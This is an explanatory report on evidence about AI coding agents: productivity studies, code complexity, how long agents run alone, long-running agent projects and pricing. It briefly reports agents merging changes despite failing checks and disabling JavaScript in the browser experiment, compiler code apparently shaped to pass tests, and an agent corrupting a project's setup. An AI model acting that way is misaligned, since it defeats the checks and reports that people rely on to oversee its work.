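The effects on quality lasted. The researchers scanned each project with SonarQube, a program that reads code without running it and flags likely errors, security holes and passages that will be hard to maintain. Its warnings rose by 30%, though some would have been false alarms. Cognitive complexity, a score for how hard the code is to follow, rose by 42%.

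Both measures are totals for the whole codebase, so they tend to rise as a project grows. In a further analysis of how size, speed and quality affected one another over time, Cursor had no clear effect of its own on warnings, so most of the extra warnings seem to have come from writing more code rather than worse code. Cursor still raised complexity by about 9% in that analysis.

Complex code is slower to change, which might explain some of the fading speed gain. But the researchers estimate that complexity would have had to increase about threefold to cancel Cursor's benefit, far more than it did. They think many developers also got frustrated and stopped using the tool. Projects were still faster in months when someone edited the Cursor instructions, which suggests active use. But people may edit those instructions mainly in busy months, so this is only modest evidence that the gain faded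 because developers stopped using Cursor.

The study doesn't compare using agents with using no AI. Many developers in both groups probably used completion or chat without leaving a trace, and projects that adopted Cursor before November 2024 did so before it had an agent. The study reports that restricting the analysis to later adopters didn't change the main results.

### Adding an agent to an AI editor

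The ideal way to measure what autonomy adds would be to give an agent to teams that already have AI help. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* comes close to this with public projects. It covers 117 projects whose files showed that developers used an AI code editor before an agent opened its first pull request, and 401 whose files showed no sign of an AI editor at any time. A further gain in the projects that already had an editor is more likely to come from the agent, because any capable AI tool might have given the other projects part of their gain.

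Most projects in both groups adopted agents in the spring and summer of 2025, so they had similar models available. Each group's comparison projects had the same history of AI editors. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Agent was the first visible AI tool | AI editor came first |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% (23% to 51%) | +3% (−14% to +23%) |
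| Lines added | +77% (44% to 116%) | −6% (−35% to +36%) |
| Warnings | +18% (7% to 29%) | +19% (−5% to +49%) |
| Complexity | +35% (20% to 51%) | +43% (14% to 79%) |

In projects where the agent was the first AI tool, commits more than doubled in the first month, and the number of lines added was still well above normal six months later. Commits in projects that had already used an AI editor rose by 16–28% for about three months, then fell to roughly 35% below the expected level by the sixth month. The difference in commits between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

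On these figures, agents added little lasting speed to projects that already had AI help, but those projects' code still became more complex. The study's summary reports that complexity rose by about 39% across both groups. The first version of *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* reported 35%, based on 167 editor-first projects instead of 117.

The editors (Copilot, Cursor and Windsurf) offered supervised agents by then, so this isn't quite a test of agents against completion and chat. Some teams were only moving from a supervised agent to one that opens its own pull requests. The editor-first projects were also much larger, with an average of about 8,100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) against 1,500, and there were only 73 projects to compare them with. Bigger projects may take longer to review and merge an agent's work.

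The complexity result has problems too. In the editor-first group, complexity was already unusually high two months before the first agent pull request, so the agents can't have caused all of the rise. The researchers acknowledge that some differences before adoption are a concern.

### Companies using the models of 2026

The open-source studies mostly cover tools from 2024 and 2025. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied Microsoft's early 2026 rollout of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, two agents that developers use from the terminal. Microsoft's engineers already had Copilot's agent mode, and had used its completion and chat for years, so this is another study of what an agent adds to existing assistance.

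The researchers followed engineers who used either tool in the week of January 5. They used the output of colleagues who used neither tool to predict how many pull requests these engineers would have merged without the tools, after checking how closely the two groups' output had moved together over the previous 15 months. Adopters merged 24% more than predicted (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a decline small enough to be chance. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened the previous October, they found no effect, as expected.

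This result is more favourable than the 3% for editor-first projects, although the two intervals overlap. The earliest adopters were probably keen, and something else may have changed for them in January. Engineers were much more likely to try Copilot CLI if their colleagues had already done so, so whole teams may have adopted it together, perhaps while working to the same deadline.

Microsoft employees wrote the study, and Microsoft sells Copilot, so one result deserves particular caution. Engineers merged 25% more in weeks when they used Copilot CLI than in weeks without it, but only 11% more in weeks when they used Claude Code. The researchers suggest that people may have used the two tools for different tasks, or that Copilot CLI fits Microsoft's way of working better. Both tools are agents with similar freedom to act, so autonomy can't easily explain a gap this large.

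*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company for longer. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code. From early 2025 to April 2026, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month.

Not all of that came from AI. The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change in colleagues' output over the same months. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output by 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026. About 12% came as soon as a developer started, and the rest grew with use. The part that grew with use is less certain, because productive people also use the tools more. Two stricter methods, which compared adopters only with people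 who hadn't started yet, put the average gain at 14% and 18%, and neither was clearly different from zero. The researchers think these methods underestimate an effect that grows over time.

They also tried to separate the effect of better models from that of growing use by looking for jumps in output after three Anthropic releases, including Opus 4.5 and 4.6. As a check, they looked for a jump in August 2025, which they treated as a month without a release, and found one just as large. Anthropic did release Opus 4.1 that month, so the check is flawed. But company-wide use was also rising so steeply that almost any date might have shown a jump. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from newer models, and it didn't estimate a separate effect for autonomy.

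The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The company was unusually favourable to AI, and the researchers treat their result as closer to an upper limit than an average.

### Why the gain can last in a company and fade in a project

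The studies differ in whom they followed and in what help people already had.

| Study | Who adopted | Earlier AI help | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkar | 24 companies | Cursor, before its agent was the default | +39% merged pull requests |
| He and colleagues, Cursor study | 806 public projects | Mixed | +55% commits in the first month, no clear gain after the second |
| *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* | 401 public projects | None visible | +36% commits |
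| *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* | 117 public projects | AI editor | +3% commits |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Microsoft engineers | Copilot in the editor | +24% merged pull requests |
| He and colleagues, company study | 451 developers at one company | Mixed | +46% pull requests at April 2026 use |

A company can gain from agents even when each existing project returns to its old pace. Suppose a developer makes 20 commits a month to one project and an agent raises this to 30. Three months later the project needs less work, so the developer makes 20 commits there and 10 to a new one. A study of only the original project would find that the gain had vanished, even though the developer's total across the company was still 50% higher. Demirer and colleagues found that people did work on more projects after adopting agents.

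In the company study, adopting AI raised a developer's pull requests by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be chance. New repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference. Researchers who follow only established projects would miss much of such a gain. The slowdown METR found among developers working on large, mature projects fits the same pattern.

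Continued use matters as well. An open-source volunteer can drop a frustrating tool at any time, whereas an employee may have a manager's target to meet. Compared with weeks when they didn't use command-line agents, Microsoft engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used them on three days, and 50% more when they used them on five or more. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill made the same kind of comparison for 16,223 Microsoft engineers in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (2026). According to He and colleagues, they found about 40% more pull requests in the weeks of heaviest Copilot use. Some of these differences probably arise because engineers both use the tools more and merge more in busy weeks. But if use does matter, a gain should disappear when people stop using the tool.

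Better tools may be another reason Microsoft's gain lasted longer than that of the Cursor projects, as Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest. The studies also count different things, and a team can merge more pull requests without making many more commits.

### Less human review

At the company with the doubling target, the total number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of people reviewing them rose by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Human reviewers handled most of their extra load by approving changes without comment. Only 21% of pull requests received a written comment from a human reviewer, down from 39%.

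He and colleagues found no matching rise in reverted changes. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. But bug-fix pull requests grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for pull requests overall, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes addressed old faults or new ones.

Reverts are a rough measure of quality because someone has to notice a fault and decide to undo the whole change. Code can work correctly and still be needlessly hard to follow, which was the main problem in the open-source projects. Neither the Microsoft study nor the study of the company with the doubling target measured complexity, so both could have missed this problem.

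## How long developers leave agents to work alone

In everyday use, a coding agent usually works for less than a minute before it stops and the developer takes over. Companies that sell agents publish accounts of them working on projects for days with nobody steering them. If few people start such long runs, most of the gains among ordinary users must come from short runs with a person nearby.

### Typical runs and the longest ones

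Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses Claude Code logs to time each turn, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had barely changed in months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes around the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because many new users joined and others returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower work tasks.

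A turn is only part of a task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each user message led to around ten actions on average, such as reading a file or running a command. People made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but 20% of those on how to do it. Claude classified the decisions, so these shares depend on what the model counted as a decision.

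Even a 45-second turn can therefore involve a fair amount of agency. Ten such actions would take a person five minutes by hand, at 30 seconds each. That estimate is probably too high, because someone using chat would paste in several files at once and skip some steps, but it suggests that agents can save time without running for long.

Interviews with developers are consistent with the logs. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that people working on production software usually delegated small tasks that took an agent between a few dozen seconds and a minute. The longer runs it describes, of 15 to 25 minutes, came from prototypes and from unusually advanced users.

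The logs probably undercount long runs, since both of Anthropic's reports cover interactive sessions. Anthropic acknowledges that non-interactive use, such as agents started by a script, makes up a substantial share of activity.

Anthropic argues that current models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It relies partly on METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. But an agent might finish such a task in 40 minutes. Anthropic warns that human task time and agent working time aren't directly comparable, so the size of any unused capability is unknown.

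Anthropic's own staff did step in less as the models improved. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks (again as judged by Claude) doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

### Approving, interrupting and answering questions

By default, Claude Code users must approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

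Anthropic thinks people move from checking every step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. And people who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the tool more from the start.

Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. When Claude stopped on its own, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and in 12% of cases it needed a password or some other access. A more capable model would avoid some of these stops but not all, because only the user knows which approach they prefer or has the password.

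Some people don't formally review the finished work either. Amplifying's *Autonomy*, an index still in preview, examined 230 agent pull requests merged in May and early June 2026 in projects that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars. It found no human reviewer for 44.3% of them. However, ten stars is a low threshold, so many of these may be one-person projects with no one else to review the code. The owner may also have read the code without recording a review.

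### A few users do most of the parallel work

Cursor reports that over four weeks in 2026 the most active tenth of its users consumed nearly two-thirds of all tokens, averaging about 17 times as many per person as the other nine-tenths. In the most engaged group, 86.6% started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the 90th percentile. On a single day in June, 81% of the first group and 15% of the second used subagents, which are agents that the main agent starts for part of a job.

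These gaps come partly from the method. Cursor grouped people by how many tokens they used, and running several agents uses more tokens, so people who work that way are likely to land in the top group. Starting a second chat also doesn't necessarily mean leaving both agents alone, since it might be a quick question while the first agent finishes. Still, three-quarters of users in the upper-middle band didn't overlap agents at all, so parallel work can't explain much of what that band gains.

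Products now make long runs easier to start. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (July 2026) lists background and scheduled sessions in Claude Code, and a "Goal mode" and automations in Codex. At the most autonomous end of his scale, software takes tasks from a backlog and starts agents on them, and a person steps in only when something fails.

### Longer conversations and finished changes

Cursor also counted how many conversations with its cloud agents led to a pull request in June 2026. The last row of this table is the product of the two rows above it.

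| | One turn | 12 or more turns |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that opened a pull request | About a third | More than four in five |
| Share of those pull requests merged | 67% | 59% |
| Conversations that led to a merged pull request | About 22% | At least 47% |

Developers who keep talking to the agent are about twice as likely to end up with a merged change, but they get fewer merged changes per message. 100 one-turn conversations take 100 messages and yield about 22 merged changes. 100 long conversations yield between 47 and 59 but take at least 1,200 messages, which works out to at most five merged changes per 100 messages. Long conversations may produce larger changes, so they aren't necessarily a worse use of time.

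The figures show that many changes by "unattended" agents involve a lot of human direction before anyone merges them. They don't show that sending more messages would rescue a failing task, because people give up early when the first result looks hopeless and carry on when it looks promising. Some one-turn conversations may also have been questions that never needed a pull request.

### Whole tasks or small steps

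For *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft developers direct Cursor's agent, which they had asked them to use on open issues in projects the developers had contributed to. The developers worked on 33 issues in sessions of about an hour. They dropped four for outside reasons and were satisfied with the fix for 16 of the other 29 (55%).

Some developers gave the agent the entire issue and asked for a solution, and they succeeded on 38% of issues. Others divided the work themselves and assigned one piece at a time, checking each before going on. They succeeded on 83% of issues but used more prompts, averaging 11 per issue compared with 7 for developers who delegated the whole task.

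The developers chose their own approach, and each percentage covers fewer than 20 issues. One participant said he trusted the agent with contained problems but had to steer it on those that touched several parts of the code. If others chose the same way, the stepwise issues would have been harder, and the true advantage of working stepwise would be larger. But developers who could divide a problem into pieces may have succeeded because they understood it better. Developers also succeeded on 11 of the 14 issues where they wrote some of the code themselves, compared with 5 of the 15 where they wrote none.

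Participants rarely did other work while the agent ran, although Cursor allowed it. They followed its actions live for 84% of prompts. One developer who edited alongside the agent found that it had duplicated part of the fix. Another developer abandoned an issue after the agent ran a long series of commands that corrupted the project's setup. Participants stopped the agent early in 39% of responses with more than three actions, and in 9% of shorter ones.

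Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that people may behave differently when a researcher is watching, and most participants had never used an agent. The agent also ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had scored slightly lower on SWE-bench in a loop than in a fixed pipeline. Newer models would probably do better with whole tasks. The study is still evidence that, in early 2025, an agent's ability to work alone was less useful than its ability to carry out steps a knowledgeable person had chosen.

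### Larger requests after new models

Sarkar and Melas-Kyriazi found a 44% rise in messages among Cursor users at 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026, a period that includes the releases of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Melas-Kyriazi reports in *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* that messages with simple requests rose by 22% and those with complex requests by 68%. Developers first did more of the same kind of work and moved to harder tasks four to six weeks later.

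That delay weakens one of Anthropic's arguments. Its longest turns grew smoothly, without jumping when a new model came out, and Anthropic took this as a sign that better models weren't the only cause. But if people need weeks to discover what a new model can do, a better model would also produce a smooth rise.

More messages also don't mean more autonomy. If agents were doing the same work with less supervision, people would send fewer messages. Some of the fastest growth was in requests that need little action from the model, including software architecture (52%) and learning (50%). A chat assistant that can read the codebase could answer many of those requests. The study had no comparison group without the new models, and Cursor, where Melas-Kyriazi works, may have improved its product over the same months.

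### A C compiler in two weeks

The longest projects differ from these everyday sessions. In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 agents running on Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. His scaffold was very simple. A script started a new session whenever an agent finished, and he prompted each agent to break the problem into pieces and decide what to work on next. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file, so that the others would pick something else.

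The work took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000 in model fees, and it produced a compiler of 100,000 lines. Carlini reports that the compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three processor families, and that it passed 99% of most compiler test suites.

Carlini didn't steer the agents as they worked, but he put most of his effort into their tests and working environment. When new features kept breaking old ones, he added automatic checks that stopped agents from saving such changes. When the agents tried to compile the kernel, all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then had GCC, a long-established compiler, compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and left the rest to the new compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault had to be in the new compiler's files, so each agent could hunt for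 a different bug. Carlini supplied this search method as a fixed rule, much like the halving search for a faulty version described earlier.

Outsiders confirmed much of this but also found serious faults. *CCC vs GCC* (harshanu.space, 2026) reports that the compiler translated all 2,844 C files in a Linux build without an error. But the build then failed with about 40,000 errors at linking, the step that joins the translated files into one program. Carlini had said that the compiler's own linker was still buggy and that his demonstration used GCC's.

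The same tester compiled SQLite, a widely used database program. The compiled program gave correct answers but took 2 hours 6 minutes to run a benchmark that a GCC build without optimisation finished in 10 seconds. One query took about 98% of that time, and simple operations ran only one to seven times slower, so the overall ratio of 737 exaggerates the typical slowdown. The "hello world" example in the project's own instructions also failed to compile on some fresh installations.

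Chris Lattner, who built the widely used compiler Clang, read the code and its history. In *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026), he compares the code to the work of a strong undergraduate team and finds nothing new in its design. He thinks several choices served to pass the tests and wouldn't generalise. He also points out that the model had learned from the established compiler projects GCC and LLVM, and had in effect translated large parts of them. Building a compiler is close to an ideal job for an unattended agent, because decades of public code show how to do it and thousands of existing tests check the result. Those tests missed most of the faults that remained.

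### Cursor's browser and a much smaller one

Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes an experiment in which Cursor's agents built a web browser. Lin first gave all the agents equal status and let them claim tasks in a shared file. Twenty agents did only as much work as two or three, because most were waiting for access to the file. After he fixed the waiting, agents still avoided the difficult parts. In the version that worked, most of the agents had less choice than before. Some planned and handed out tasks, others carried them out without coordinating, and another judged at the end of each cycle whether to continue.

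The FastRender agents ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines. About 2,000 agents were running at the peak, Wilson Lin said in an interview with the programmer and blogger Simon Willison. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) reports that people could stop a run but not redirect it. People prepared the instructions, supplied the official web specifications, and gave the agents reference images to compare with their own screenshots.

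Lin mentions trillions of tokens but no price. *Cursor is better at marketing than coding* estimates the total at 10 to 20 trillion. If the average price were 20 cents per million tokens, 10 trillion tokens would cost $2 million.

The browser could load Wikipedia and CNN, but slowly. JavaScript, which most modern websites need, was off because an agent had disabled it while others were still building that part. The agents had also imported an existing library for some of the page layout, although the aim was to start from scratch. Lin said his instructions hadn't ruled this out.

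When the critic behind emsh.cat tried to compile the published code, it failed with 34 errors. Agents had been merging changes despite failing checks. Lin told Willison that he had accepted a steady rate of small errors because making every change perfect would have slowed the agents down. After Cursor added build instructions, Willison got a working browser window (*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, 2026). Oliver Medhurst, a former Mozilla engineer, was impressed that it worked at all but called it "incredibly bloated" in The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*. He pointed to two other browser projects, Ladybird and Servo, that do much more with about a million lines each.

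The critic, who goes by embedding-shape, then built a rival browser alone by directing one Codex agent. Embedding-shape's *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch in 20K LOC* lists the rules as three days of work and no third-party Rust libraries. The finished browser had 20,000 lines of code, about a fiftieth of Cursor's total. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, reports that it displayed his blog correctly apart from a missing image. He had thought a project like this would need many agents and millions of lines.

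Both projects used GPT-5.2, at least in part, so the comparison nearly holds the model fixed while the amount of supervision changes. A skilled person steering one agent built a basic browser about as well as hundreds of agents working unattended for a week. But nobody has compared the two browsers feature by feature, and the larger one may handle pages the smaller one can't.

Two of Cursor's other experiments were closer to ordinary work. In one, a long-running agent made the company's video rendering 25 times faster, and Cursor merged the code. The other converted Cursor's interface from one software framework to another, which took more than three weeks and changed several hundred thousand lines. In January 2026, the converted code passed the automatic checks but still needed careful human review.

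### A product with no hand-written code

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that spent five months building an internal product without typing any code. Codex wrote the application, its tests and its documentation. The product had daily users inside the company and some test users outside it. A commentary on martinfowler.com, also called *Harness Engineering*, puts the product at more than a million lines of code.

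Single Codex runs often lasted more than six hours, many of them overnight. People set the direction throughout the project, unlike in Cursor's one long unattended run. The team tried giving Codex one giant instruction file, but it crowded out the task, so they replaced it with a short guide to where the information was. According to ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code*, the team also gave up human code review.

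Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand. That estimate comes from the people who did the work, and METR's first trial showed that such judgements can be wrong. The comparison is also with having no AI, so it doesn't show how much faster the team was than it would have been with chat. Outsiders have had less to inspect than with the compiler or the browser. The commentary on martinfowler.com questions the goal more than the result, arguing that a good setup should direct people's effort to where it matters most and needn't remove them.

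### What the same projects would take through chat

A rough calculation can put a price on doing this work in a chat window. The compiler's agents generated 140 million tokens for 100,000 lines of finished code, or 1,400 tokens a line. A line of code is only about ten tokens long, so more than 99% of the output went into reasoning, commands and code that didn't survive. Suppose that a chat assistant produces 10,000 tokens per reply, including its reasoning, and that a person needs three minutes to paste the result, run it and report back. The person's time in hours is then

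(lines × 1,400 / 10,000) × 3 / 60

| Project | Lines of code | Chat replies | Person's time | Reported time with agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-agent browser | 20,000 | 2,800 | 140 hours | 3 days |
| C compiler | 100,000 | 14,000 | 700 hours | 2 weeks |
| Cursor's browser | 1,000,000 | 140,000 | 7,000 hours | About a week |
| OpenAI's product | 1,000,000 | 140,000 | 7,000 hours | 5 months |

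These estimates could easily be several times too high or too low. A person reading each reply would stop the agents from pursuing many dead ends, but would also need time to think. The last column also leaves out the time people spent preparing Cursor's and Carlini's scaffolds.

The small browser would take one person three or four weeks through chat, which is tedious but realistic. The compiler would take about four months. At $100 an hour, that is $70,000 of someone's time, compared with $20,000 in model fees plus an unknown amount of Carlini's time. A company that needed a compiler might pay that, but hardly anyone would for an experiment. Seven thousand hours is three and a half years of full-time work, so chat isn't a realistic way to produce as much code as the two largest projects did. The smaller rival to Cursor's browser suggests that much of the code in Cursor's was unnecessary.

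Code completion would have left even more to the person, who would have had to design each program and know roughly what to type. People have written compilers and browsers that way for decades, but it took them months or years.

Most of the hours in the table are spent pasting and running, which a fixed pipeline could also do. For much of the compiler project, a script could have picked the next failing test, sent it to the model with the relevant code, and kept any patch that passed. This would have worked less well for bugs with a cause somewhere unexpected and for conflicts between two agents' changes. None of these projects tried such a pipeline, so they are much stronger evidence that automation is useful on large jobs than that the model has to choose its own steps.

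They are also evidence that the loop needs a strong model. Carlini had given earlier models the same compiler task. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. Programmers had already put GPT-4 into similar loops with access to files in 2023. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) describes those early tools as "delegation mechanics without delegation capability".

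## Convenience, pricing and the sellers' incentives

Convenience and the sellers' incentives could have made agents popular even if they solved no more problems than a chat assistant running the same model.

If this account is right, use of agents should jump when a product makes them the default or hides their cost, and fall when customers have to pay for each run. Employers who reward heavy use should get more use but no more finished work. The account would be weaker if customers kept buying after seeing the full bill, if developers chose agents when completion cost them nothing extra, or if agents raised output in comparisons where nobody involved had a product to sell.

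### From flat fees to paying by use

Copilot's flat subscription suited code completion because each suggestion takes little computing power. A single request to an agent can start a long series of model calls, so the flat subscription was a poor fit for agents.

Cursor ran into problems early with charging by the request. Its $20 monthly plan included 500 requests, and a request to one of Anthropic's Sonnet models counted as two. As of February 2025, an agent run stopped after 25 tool calls, such as reading a file or running a command, and continuing used up another request, according to Cursor's *Agent is ready and UI refresh* (2025). On June 16 Cursor replaced the request limit with a limit on computing cost and added a $200 plan. Willison (2025), in *Cursor*, quotes the company's explanation that newer models could use more tokens on longer tasks. The company said most customers' costs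 had stayed fairly constant, but the hardest requests cost about ten times as much as simple ones.

Some customers received unexpected bills, and Cursor (2025) apologised and offered refunds. The revised plan included unlimited code completion, unlimited use of whichever model Cursor picked automatically, and $20 a month of usage of leading models at their makers' prices.

GitHub kept its older arrangement for another year, until Copilot began charging by tokens on June 1, 2026. In announcing the change, GitHub (2026) acknowledged that a quick chat question and an agent session lasting several hours could cost a customer the same, and that it had absorbed much of the growing expense. Use had grown so fast that Microsoft temporarily stopped accepting new individual subscribers, according to Neowin's *It's official* (2026). Subscriptions still cost $10 to $39 a month and now include credits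 worth the same amount. Chat and agents use these credits but completion doesn't, so GitHub evidently finds completion cheap enough to include without a limit.

### What one agent run costs

In mid-2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 cost $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, according to TechBriefly (2025). Suppose a programmer uses this model in three ways. A completion reads 2,000 tokens of nearby code and writes 30. A chat answer reads 6,000 tokens and writes 1,000. An agent takes 30 steps to fix a bug and writes 500 tokens at each step. It starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and every step adds 2,000 tokens to the record that the model reads again before the next one. In total, the agent reads

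30 × 10,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 29) = 1,170,000 tokens

Only 68,000 of these are new. Sellers usually discount text that the model has just read, and in the last row of the table, this text is assumed to cost a tenth of the normal price.

| | Completion | Chat answer | Agent run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | 2,000 | 6,000 | 1,170,000 |
| Tokens written | 30 | 1,000 | 15,000 |
| Price without the discount | $0.03 | $0.17 | $18.68 |
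| Price with the discount | $0.03 | $0.17 | $3.80 |

Even with the discount, the agent run costs 23 times as much as the chat answer and nearly 120 times as much as the completion. The gap with completion is wider in practice, because completion usually runs on a smaller and cheaper model. The token counts are invented, but $3.80 is a realistic price for a run. On Cursor's own benchmark in November 2026, the average cost of an agent task ranged from $0.31 to $10.51, depending on the model.

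One chat answer rarely fixes a bug, though. If this bug took eight answers, chat would cost $1.32 and the agent would cost $2.48 more, which is about a minute and a half of pay for a developer earning $100 an hour. Eight rounds of pasting and testing, at three minutes each, would take 24 minutes. The agent is therefore cheaper if it needs less than about 22 minutes of the developer's attention, even if it produces the same fix.

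### Who profits from a long run

Let T be the number of tokens a customer uses in a month and c the seller's cost per token. A seller who charges a flat fee F earns

F − c·T

while a seller who charges a price p for each token earns

(p − c)·T

More tokens reduce profit under a flat fee and increase it under metering, as long as p is higher than c. Suppose a customer starts one $3.80 agent run on each of 21 working days. A company that buys the tokens at that price and charges the customer a flat $20 loses about $60. It would make about $16.50 if the customer asked for one chat answer a day instead. The model maker that sells the tokens takes in about $80 from the agent runs, compared with $3.50 from the chat answers.

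Cursor was a flat-fee reseller. 鲍's *AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, a Chinese account of the company's rise, reports that its gross margin was persistently negative, meaning that serving customers cost more than they paid. An employee told reporters that Cursor's purchases had once made up 40–50% of Anthropic's revenue. Cursor has since developed its own cheaper models.

Cursor made its agent the default, and GitHub launched agent mode, when their pricing plans gave them reason to want shorter runs. This complicates the idea that agents spread because they were profitable to sell. The companies may have accepted losses to win customers or keep up with rivals, which is also a commercial incentive, but one that only makes sense if customers want agents.

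Cursor looked for ways to charge for long runs. Soon after the default changed, *Preview of version 47*, a summary of the company's plans by the user soorfett, described an upcoming mode for longer and harder tasks that would be priced by use.

Anthropic has a more direct interest in long runs. It earned $13.06 billion from usage charges and $3.22 billion from subscriptions in the first half of 2026, according to 极客公园's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), a Chinese article on the company's filing to go public. In the third quarter, people on its Enterprise plan who didn't use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average, while the top 5% of those who did use it spent about 20 times as much. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* explains that customers pay Anthropic more when each task uses more tokens.

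Competition limits how far a seller that charges by usage can profit from longer runs. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors Opus 5.5 had cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. After such a cut, customers have to run about 67% more tasks before revenue returns to its earlier level. A company that could make runs longer and charge for them would have no reason to cut the cost per task.

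### What the revenue shows

Claude Code reached $1 billion in annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a year) within six months of its public launch, and more than $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). Cursor's annualised revenue grew from more than $500 million in mid-2025 to a reported $2.7 billion about a year later.

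Later figures are for Anthropic as a whole. The last two come from Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), and the others come from Futurum Group.

| Date | Anthropic's annualised revenue |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | $1 billion |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion |
| February 2026 | $14 billion |
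| April 2026 | $30 billion |
| May 2026 | More than $47 billion |
| End of July 2026 | More than $65 billion |
| End of October 2026 | $81 billion |

In February 2026, Claude Code made up about 18% of the total. Coding as a whole made up a larger share, because companies such as Cursor also buy Anthropic's models for their own tools.

Customers probably wouldn't spend so much on agents if they got nothing from them. But we can't tell from sales how much of the value comes from the agent and how much from the newer model sold with it. Spending is also a poor measure of benefit, since an agent that wastes half its tokens costs twice as much as one that does the same work without waste. InfoQ cites a programmer who had spent $2,000 a week on Cursor, then moved to a Claude Code subscription and reported getting as much done for a tenth of the price.

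### Cursor's default and its users

Cursor had 2.5 completion users for every agent user in March 2025. About a year later, it had two agent users for every completion user, so the ratio of agent users to completion users rose fivefold, from 0.4 to 2.

Cursor made the agent its default mode on February 19, 2025, promising to end confusion between separate modes for chat, larger edits and agents. People who opened the panel to ask a simple question then got the agent unless they chose another mode, so "agent users" may include many people who only wanted chat. One person on Cursor's forum didn't want an agent and asked for alternatives. In July 2025 Cursor also removed manual mode, in which people chose the files for the model to edit, according to Cursor Fan (2025), an unofficial copy of the release notes.

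The new default can't explain the reversal by itself, because the agent was already the default when Cursor had 2.5 completion users per agent user. Its effect may have been delayed, since some people may not have installed the new version by March and habits take time to change. But much better models also came out over the following year, and the ratio doesn't show how much of the change came from them and how much from the product's design.

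The number of completion users may have grown even as the ratio of agent users to completion users rose. Suppose Cursor had 100,000 completion users and 40,000 agent users in March 2025. If those numbers later grew to 200,000 and 400,000, there would be two agent users for each completion user, although the number of completion users had doubled. The ratio also reflects the number of users rather than how much they use each tool, so a programmer who accepts 100 completions and sends the agent one question counts once in each group.

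Pricing became less favourable to agents during that year. Under the July 2025 plan, completion was unlimited, while an agent using a leading model the user chose drew on a $20 allowance. Developers still moved towards agents. This is some evidence against the idea that hidden costs drove the move, although agents on automatically chosen models remained unlimited and many developers' employers pay the bill.

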